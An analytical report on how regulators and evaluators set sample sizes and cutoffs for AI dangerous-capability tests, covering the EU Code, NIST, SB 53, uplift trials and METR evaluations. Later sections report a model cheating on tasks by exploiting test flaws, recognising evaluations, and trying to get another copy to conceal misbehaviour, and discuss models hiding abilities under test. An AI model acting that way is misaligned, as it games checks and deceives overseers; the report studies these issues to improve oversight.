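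Developers can also change their tiers. They must log what they changed and why, and give the Commission the new version of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but they don't need its permission. They must confirm a framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but the Code doesn't require them to fix their tiers before seeing any test results, whereas a drug company has to register its main outcome before a trial. A developer that raises a tier after an early test has to explain the change, which may deter it from raising the tier if the explanation would look bad.

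### An exemption based on comparing scores

The Code comes closest to setting its own cutoff for test results in an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer of such a model doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the exemption covers every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

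To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on any of the lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and have no other reason to believe the risk has materially increased. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe.

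A developer could read the margin of error as permission to ignore any difference that isn't statistically significant. The exemption would then be a no-difference cutoff and would reward small tests, as in the smoke alarm example. Suppose the reference model can answer 60% of questions of some kind and the new model can answer 70%. If the benchmark has 100 questions and the two scores vary independently, the difference has about a 32% chance of being significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 questions, the chance is more than 99%.

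Comparing raw scores without any margin would also work badly. On a 100-question benchmark, a new model exactly as capable as the reference would score higher by luck almost half the time.

The Code also requires developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that the cutoff applies to a confidence bound. The developer would then have to show that the new model isn't better by more than some small amount. If both models scored 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions, the upper bound on the new model's advantage would be about eight percentage points. Lowering that bound to three points would take about 1,440 questions at the same scores. The Commission could clarify which reading it expects by naming a maximum difference that the benchmarks must rule out.

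The exemption could also let capabilities drift upward gradually. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and the criteria don't clearly prevent an exempt model from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of five successive models scored two points higher than the one before, the fifth would be ten points above the original reference, even though each increase looked minor.

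### What the Commission sees, and what it can do

A developer that follows the Code sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, a description of the elicitation, and a detailed justification for treating the risk as acceptable. This requirement resembles the reporting rule that stops an applicant from submitting only the best of several runs, except that the developer judges which results are relevant.

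The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could reveal that the model refused to answer or that a software fault spoiled its attempts. If such problems affected 10% of attempts, at least one would appear among five random samples about 41% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing one would take 29 samples, for the same reason that the smoke alarm maker needed 29 fires to rule out a 10% failure rate. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that it needs them.

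Since the Code is voluntary, departing from it isn't in itself illegal, but the developer must then show another way it meets the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could begin to demand information, examine models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The drafters give their reasons for avoiding fixed requirements in the Code's opening principles: ways of measuring and reducing these risks are still developing, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and other methods should be accepted if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. CSET described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations in other countries.

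The experts who chaired the drafting called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but warned about how the Commission would apply it. They recommended reviewing it about every two years and expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also worried that nobody in the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. This gap matters more for this kind of rule than for one that sets fixed numbers. Anyone can check whether a developer ran 1,000 questions, but judging whether its elicitation was state of the art requires knowing what the best evaluators can do.

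### American and international guidance

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software runs and scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices in the draft are voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

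Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticised the draft for treating the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and called for repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. The researchers' own study of 14 models, which ran each task five times, found that accuracy had risen steadily while consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved only slightly. A single run can't distinguish a model that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that fails any task 30% of the time. The difference matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can eventually succeed with the second model by trying again.

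The researchers also suggested using reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft systems. This would add a cutoff for results to what is otherwise advice about test design. But the thresholds would concern whether a model works dependably enough for its users, and a model can also perform dangerous tasks dependably.

A second publication, AI 800-3, deals with the margin of error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider range has a larger margin of error because the benchmark contains only some of the questions evaluators could have asked. In NIST's data on 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider range.

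Whether evaluators estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions or on questions of that kind in general can decide whether the model meets a cutoff. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the model answers each one ten times. It gets 40% of the questions right nine times in ten and the rest right one time in ten, for an average score of 42%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its accuracy is about 43% for those particular questions and about 47% for questions of that kind in general. If a tier required the upper bound to be below 45%, the model would qualify on the first measure but not the second. For a dangerous capability, the general measure is usually the right one, since attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions. NIST advises evaluators to state which measure they use but leaves the choice to them, because it believes no single formula suits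 every evaluation.

A NIST draft from August 2026 on testing AI systems more generally shows the same preference for flexibility, because requirements and methods vary a lot between applications (NIST, 2026). It offers organisations a structure for building their own evaluations instead of a standard test, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. NIST has also started running its own tests on data that models haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that the programme would begin with models that process both images and text. Hidden test data would stop providers from training on the question bank, a problem the Chinese standard leaves unsolved.

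The United States also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on methods for evaluating advanced AI. Its ten members include the EU, the UK, Japan and Singapore. The network's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, builds on NIST's draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. It recommends power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, but it also advises evaluators to balance power against their budget and sets no minimum level of power. It also recommends documenting each change to the prompts and how it affected the results, which would make it harder for evaluators to try several versions and report only a convenient one.

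The network's document covers how to run a test but not how to interpret the result. It also excludes several kinds of evaluation directly relevant to dangerous capabilities, including tests of models that act on their own, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess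 whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and a board committee would receive the reports.

The accord therefore regulates neither the design of a capability test nor its result. The auditor checks that the company's procedures work as the company intended, and even a very weak test can meet that standard. For example, an alarm maker's procedure might be to light five fires and ship any alarm that sounds in at least four. An auditor who confirmed that the maker lit five fires and counted correctly would find the procedure working as intended. But an alarm that fails in 20% of fires would pass this test 74% of the time.

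According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may later write their own rules for test design. The accord also states that it might make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

The administration took this approach because it generally prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a preference the vice president defended at the launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the approach as a change of direction. Its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of the most advanced models before release.

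The independence of the auditors has drawn criticism. In November, Fortune published *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a column with the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" and a headline that called the accord's gap a "giant loophole." Desai's company sells AI audits of this kind and could gain from stricter rules on who may perform them. The question is still reasonable, because a company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring external evaluators to have relevant expertise and no financial dependence on the developer. A developer may go without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

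### Making a developer keep to its own cutoff

California took another approach in SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the size of the tests, but developers must follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

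A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a cutoff it sets for itself is binding only until the developer replaces it. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague thresholds. It's harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act on "significant" capabilities than a promise to act when a model solves half of a named set of tasks, so a developer that publishes a number takes on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid.

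| Instrument | Rules on test design | Result cutoff | Who sets the numbers | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | State-of-the-art tests and elicitation, with no minimum sample or power | Required, as risk tiers | The developer | Demands for information, recalls or fines under the Act |
| NIST publications | Voluntary advice | None | The evaluator | Nothing |
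| International network's best practice | Voluntary advice, including power analysis | None | The evaluator | Nothing |
| White House accord | None | None | The company, for its own controls | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes its own approach | The developer describes its own thresholds | The developer | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

The federal position could change in early 2027. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy across the government. Crowell & Moring noted reports that the force would deliver an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February.

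## Can AI capability tests meet either kind of rule?

Current rules for AI models let developers set nearly all the numerical requirements for tests. If a regulator set its own, such as a minimum statistical power or a limit on a confidence bound, tests would have to be able to meet them. Existing tests can do so for common kinds of harm. Most tests for rare harms, and most trials of how much a model helps people, are far too small, and a larger sample would fix only part of the problem.

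### How many prompts are enough?

Kaur checked whether eight published sets of test questions are large enough to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one that does so for 0.5%. At the one-sided 5% level, a set of 250 prompts detects the difference 15% of the time, and the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, detects it 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A regulator that required an 80% chance of detecting this difference would reject all eight sets.

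Showing that a single model's harm rate is below a limit takes far fewer prompts. If the model gives no harmful answers, 299 prompts are enough to rule out a 1% rate, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. The same set can therefore be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% but much too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

For very rare harms, even a huge set helps little. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts and an acceptable one to half that share. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by about:

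e^(−np/2)

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. With that many, a run with no harmful answers halves the odds that the model is the unacceptable one only if p is at least 1.4 in 100,000. If p is lower, a regulator that first thought the two models equally likely would still be less than 67% sure that it had the acceptable one. Even if the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, this minimum would fall only by half.

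The paper is a single-author preprint from a company's research lab, and it assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them. Two of the eight sets don't try to draw out harmful answers. One checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. The formulas are standard, so the doubt is mostly about real models' harm rates. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well.

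The result can also depend on what counts as one trial. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. On four prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave at least one response judged worse than a refusal. Those four prompts could account for 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Under a 1% cutoff on the raw score, the model fails if each prompt is a trial but may pass if each response is. In nine safety documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

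### Can better tests replace bigger ones?

A regulator can also ask for a test whose results differ greatly between safe and dangerous models. Kaur compares fixed lists of prompts with campaigns in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and adapt as they go. The table shows how far a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe or dangerous should move after each procedure finds nothing.

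| Procedure that finds nothing | Chance of success against a dangerous model | Chance of success against an acceptable model | Belief that the model is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 56% |
| 4,400 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 90% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Five campaigns | 90% each | 85% each | 88% |

One campaign that sharply separates dangerous models from others provides as much evidence as 4,400 prompts that barely separate them. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model provides little evidence. The campaigns in the last two rows have the same success rate against dangerous models, but five of the less selective campaigns give the regulator slightly less evidence than one of the more selective ones.

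Kaur made up the campaign figures to illustrate the point, and no published procedure has been shown to achieve them. The comparison also favours campaigns, because the fixed prompts must distinguish a model from one half as harmful, while the campaigns only have to distinguish models that differ much more. Even so, the table shows why a minimum number of prompts is a poor substitute for a minimum detection power.

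It also shows how an applicant could inflate its sample size. A tester who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one campaign. Counting those prompts as 100 independent trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. To get a second trial, the applicant would have to start again with a different tester.

Statistical methods can also reduce the number of prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to trick them. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each question once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times.

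Sampling 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and its altered version does so half the time. In 500 attempts, the altered version gives about 250 harmful answers. Because harmful answers are 5,000 times as common in the altered version, each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The total is 0.05 harmful answers in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000. The method matched the estimates from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

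This weakens the case for using a large fixed sample to estimate how often a model will misbehave on a known prompt. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside evaluator may not. It also covers only the prompts someone thought to try, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

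*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of rare bad behaviour using only a model's answers. The software generates prompts and searches in stages for those that produce worse and worse behaviour. If one prompt in ten reaches the first of four levels, and one in ten of those that reach each level also reaches the next, the chance of reaching the last is one in 10,000, yet each stage can be measured with a modest number of prompts. The method estimated such chances with as few as 200 queries.

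Eshra and colleagues have so far tried their method only on answers that run far too long or repeat themselves. The estimates varied greatly with how the software generated its prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use. A regulator could use the method to compare models on the same prompts, but not to show that a harm is rarer than some limit in actual use.

### Are trials of human uplift large enough?

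Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm, which the model's answers alone don't show. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends both kinds of rule for these studies. The design rule is that a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance. If a study finds no significant difference, the paper recommends an equivalence test, which requires the confidence bound to fall within a set cutoff. It also asks regulators to set uplift thresholds that trigger a mandatory review.

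Most published studies would fall far short. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations by AI companies and others, four of which don't report a sample size. The other five include studies with 8 and 10 people per condition. One evaluation found an uplift of 1.7 that was not statistically significant, so it would pass a cutoff that requires only no significant difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work, tested 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. A random half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without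 (6.6%).

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models would pass a no-difference cutoff because the difference was far from significant. They would fail a rule requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 2, but pass one with a limit of 5. The table compares these cutoffs with the design rule that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. The power figures assume equal groups, a completion rate of 6.6% without AI, and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

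| Smallest uplift of concern | Power of the trial | People per group for 95% power | Does the interval rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 28% | 520 | No |
| Triple | 70% | 161 | Yes |
| Fivefold | 99% | 53 | Yes |

The trial was too small to meet the 95% power requirement for detecting a tripling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues, who analysed the main outcome with a one-sided test, put its power at about 73% for a tripling and 36% for a doubling. The trial would still meet a rule requiring the interval to exclude a tripling, because its result was low enough.

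The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. They made these estimates in good faith, after consulting experts and running a pilot. A rule that required only an advance power calculation would have accepted the trial as strong. A rule based on the number of successes would not have, because detecting a doubling with 95% power takes about 100 completions and the trial had nine.

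Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome also happens to end at 2.62, but that outcome is the share of people who finished the whole core sequence, and it rests on nine completions. The modelled figure draws on everyone's results on all five tasks and depends on assumptions about how the tasks are related. A regulator that set an uplift limit of 2 would have to say which measure it meant, or developers could pick whichever gave the smaller bound.

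Smaller choices, such as which participants to count, can also affect the result. On the cell culture task, 69% of participants with AI succeeded against 55% of those without, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, the figures were 80% and 63%, which was significant (p = 0.025). A developer facing a no-difference cutoff would want to report everyone, while one selling the model as a laboratory assistant would prefer to report the regular attenders. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew which group anyone was in, so they could not choose the analysis to suit the result.

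A stricter significance level also has a different effect here than in a trial meant to show a benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 proposed rules, recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, to keep false positives from setting bad precedents. If a regulator used that threshold and passed any model without significant uplift, the laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling would fall from 28% to 8%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ordinary 5% level with high power because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. The guidelines have not been tested in practice, according to their limitations section.

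A trial big enough to detect a doubling with 95% power would need about 1,040 people. On the same schedule of 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend over 160,000 hours in a secure laboratory. New models would appear before the trial ended, as two did during the original eight-week trial. It would still measure what ordinary novices get out of a model. In the original trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

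### How much can scoring change the result?

Tests of models working on their own need fewer people, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The model exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden methods instead of solving the task.

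Suppose a regulator required a time horizon below 100 hours. The answer would depend on how it counted the cheating:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate below 100 hours? | Upper end below 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | No | No |

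METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval became almost meaningless. Intervals for time horizons were wide even before cheating became a problem. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

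Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer who wants the task done properly. It is riskier in a rule-out test, because a model that finds clever ways around the rules scores lower than one that completes the task as intended, and its developer has no reason to fix the cheating before the test. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes the tasks on which the model behaved worst. A regulator could require evaluators to repair the flawed tasks and rerun them, but the rule would have to be in place before anyone saw the scores.

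More long tasks would also help. If a model's true success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours is 25%, a test would need about 23 such tasks to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 50%. Just having one expert do each task once to check its length would take 920 hours. A large developer could manage that, but the tasks stop being useful as models improve, and the next cutoff would need longer ones.

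METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and so did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls critical. This judgment is closer to a belief cutoff with a strong prior than to a power rule or a limit on the score, and it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures. METR cautions that its work for OpenAI, done under a non-disclosure agreement, isn't formal oversight that the public can rely on.

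### How hard did the evaluators try?

A confidence interval around a test score assumes that the test drew out what the model can do. Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work, and the choice of scaffold can change the score a lot. Because published scores mix what the model can do with what its scaffold lets it do, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on the same tasks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR has found that on some tasks, changing how evaluators draw out a model's abilities makes a much bigger difference than moving from one version of a model to another.

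Researchers therefore often describe their scores as lower bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more computing power and more chances to resubmit their work. It calls its results a conservative lower bound on what such methods can achieve, because it left out more elaborate techniques.

A lower bound on a model's capability is enough to show that the model is dangerous, but a test meant to rule out danger needs an upper bound. Neither a minimum sample size nor a confidence-bound cutoff corrects for a poor scaffold, because both address only random error.

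A regulator could require evaluators to try several scaffolds and report the best score. Reporting the best of several results usually favors the applicant, but in a test for dangerous abilities a higher score makes the product look worse, so this rule is the cautious choice. A developer could still choose several weak scaffolds. Evaluators also have to work out which scaffolds suit a new model, often in the few weeks before release.

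Some models make this harder by recognising that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, extra prompts add little, because every answer comes from that strategy. The diesel cars that switched on their full emissions controls during official tests posed the same problem.

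METR was somewhat reassured by the bad behaviour it and OpenAI had found, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks no outside test before release can settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. A pass mark based on how often testers see a model misbehave would be easier to meet for a well-behaved model, but also for one that hides its behaviour better.

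### Could planted abilities serve as positive controls?

For an AI test, a positive control would be a model known to have a dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them.

Researchers make these models by training an ability or habit into an existing model, and call the result a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives three conditions for a good one. It must reliably show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce output with no obvious sign of tampering. Some earlier projects reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. The paper is about how to test methods for inspecting models' inner workings, but the conditions matter as much here, because a control that has become worse at everything else, or writes oddly, may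 be much easier to catch than a capable model that acquired the same ability in ordinary training.

The test needs enough controls. If evaluators find the ability in all of ten planted models, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their detection power is 74%. Showing at least 90% detection power takes 29 planted models with no misses, just as ruling out a 10% failure rate took 29 fires. Evaluators also need clean models, which lack the ability, to show that they don't report it in every model. If they classified all ten planted and ten clean models correctly, finding nothing in the applicant's model would raise a 50% prior probability that it lacks the ability to roughly 74% at worst, instead of the 90% in the earlier example.

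As in the heart-rhythm studies, the evaluators should not know which models are the controls. The controls should also vary in how hard their abilities are to elicit, since finding an ability that appears on a direct request is a much weaker test than finding one that needs skilled prompting. The greatest difficulty is deliberate underperformance. Kaur points out that if the applicant's model hides its ability under test and the control doesn't, the detection power measured on the control will be too high. Training the control to hide its ability would help only if it did so in a similar way.

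A developer would also have to be careful with models planted with dangerous abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Planting a harmless ability of similar difficulty avoids the danger, but someone then has to show that the difficulty is similar. Vaccaro and colleagues face the same problem with the safe tasks that stand in for weapons work in uplift studies. They propose accepting a stand-in only once it has been shown to predict performance on similar but distinct tasks.

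### Do test costs deter developers?

A costly drug trial discourages companies from submitting useless drugs if the chance of passing by luck is below the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. For the largest AI developers, whose annual revenue is tens of billions of dollars, that ratio is tiny. Suppose releasing a model is worth $10 billion. If a set of benchmark tests costs $100,000, a dangerous model's chance of passing would have to be below 1 in 100,000 for the developer to lose money on average by testing it. If an uplift trial with 1,000 people cost $20 million, the chance would have to be below 0.2%. At an ordinary 5% cutoff, a trial would have to cost more than $500 million to deter the developer.

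A developer that gets a bad result may lose less than the full $10 billion, because it may be able to add safeguards and release the model anyway. If the safeguards cost $50 million and cause no delay, a 5% cutoff is strict enough, because a 5% chance of saving $50 million is worth only $2.5 million and the trial costs $20 million. If the safeguards also delay the release by a month, at a cost of about $830 million, the cutoff has to be about 2%.

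The bigger problem is that the argument depends on makers of bad products staying out. A useless drug earns nothing unless the regulator approves it by mistake, so its maker won't pay for a trial it expects to fail. But a dangerous AI model can be an excellent product, so its developer will want to release it whatever the test costs. The test also costs the same for safe and dangerous models, so the fee doesn't screen out the dangerous ones.

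The same wealth weakens the objection that strict design rules cost too much. Meeting a rule that required 3,700 prompts or 29 planted models would be a small expense for a company of this size, though it might shut out a university group or a start-up. For such a company, time, expert testers and laboratory space are scarcer than money.

### The arguments for each rule

The case for a fixed minimum of statistical power or sample size is that a regulator can check it before the test begins, without trusting the developer's view of the result. For harms that appear in 1% of answers, the required sample sizes are modest. Critics can reply that a developer could meet the minimum with prompts that would not draw the harm out of any model. Supporters could answer that the developer should demonstrate the power on models in which the harm has been deliberately planted, instead of calculating it,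 but the quality of the rule would then depend on the quality of those models.

A limit on the upper confidence bound for uplift penalizes developers for weak trials, but it also fails harmless models. In a trial the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, a model that gave no help would have about a 20% chance of keeping the upper bound below 2 and about a 75% chance of keeping it below 5. The trial would need about 920 people to give that model an 80% chance of meeting the limit of 2. There is also no agreement on how much uplift is worrying. A fivefold rise from one success in a million attempts is a very different risk from a fivefold rise from one in ten, so a limit on the ratio would probably need to be paired with a limit on the absolute rate.

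Better measures would make both kinds of rule easier to meet. In the same trial, people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although hardly anyone finished the core sequence. A cutoff based on progress would use information from every participant instead of nine. But reaching an early step is less alarming than finishing, so a regulator would have to decide how much weight to give partial progress.

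Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predicting each new model's uplift from its scores, and running a new large trial only when the prediction crosses a threshold. That would let a rule keep up with monthly releases. But nine small and inconsistent studies are too few to fit such a formula with any confidence. The laboratory trial also gives reason for caution about relying on benchmarks, since models that did very well on biology questions gave novices little measurable help.

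Elicitation requirements address what may be the largest source of error, and no statistical rule can replace them. They are also the hardest to check, and the test result goes out of date quickly, because a better scaffold released a month later can make a model that has already passed more capable.

The Singapore document says that, in general, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Kaur would object that this is too sweeping, because a few hundred well-chosen prompts can rule out a common failure. Both can be right, because a test with no harmful answers can put an upper limit on how often a model gives them to similar prompts, while a rule on dangerous capabilities concerns whether anyone could get the model to help, using any prompt and any tools.
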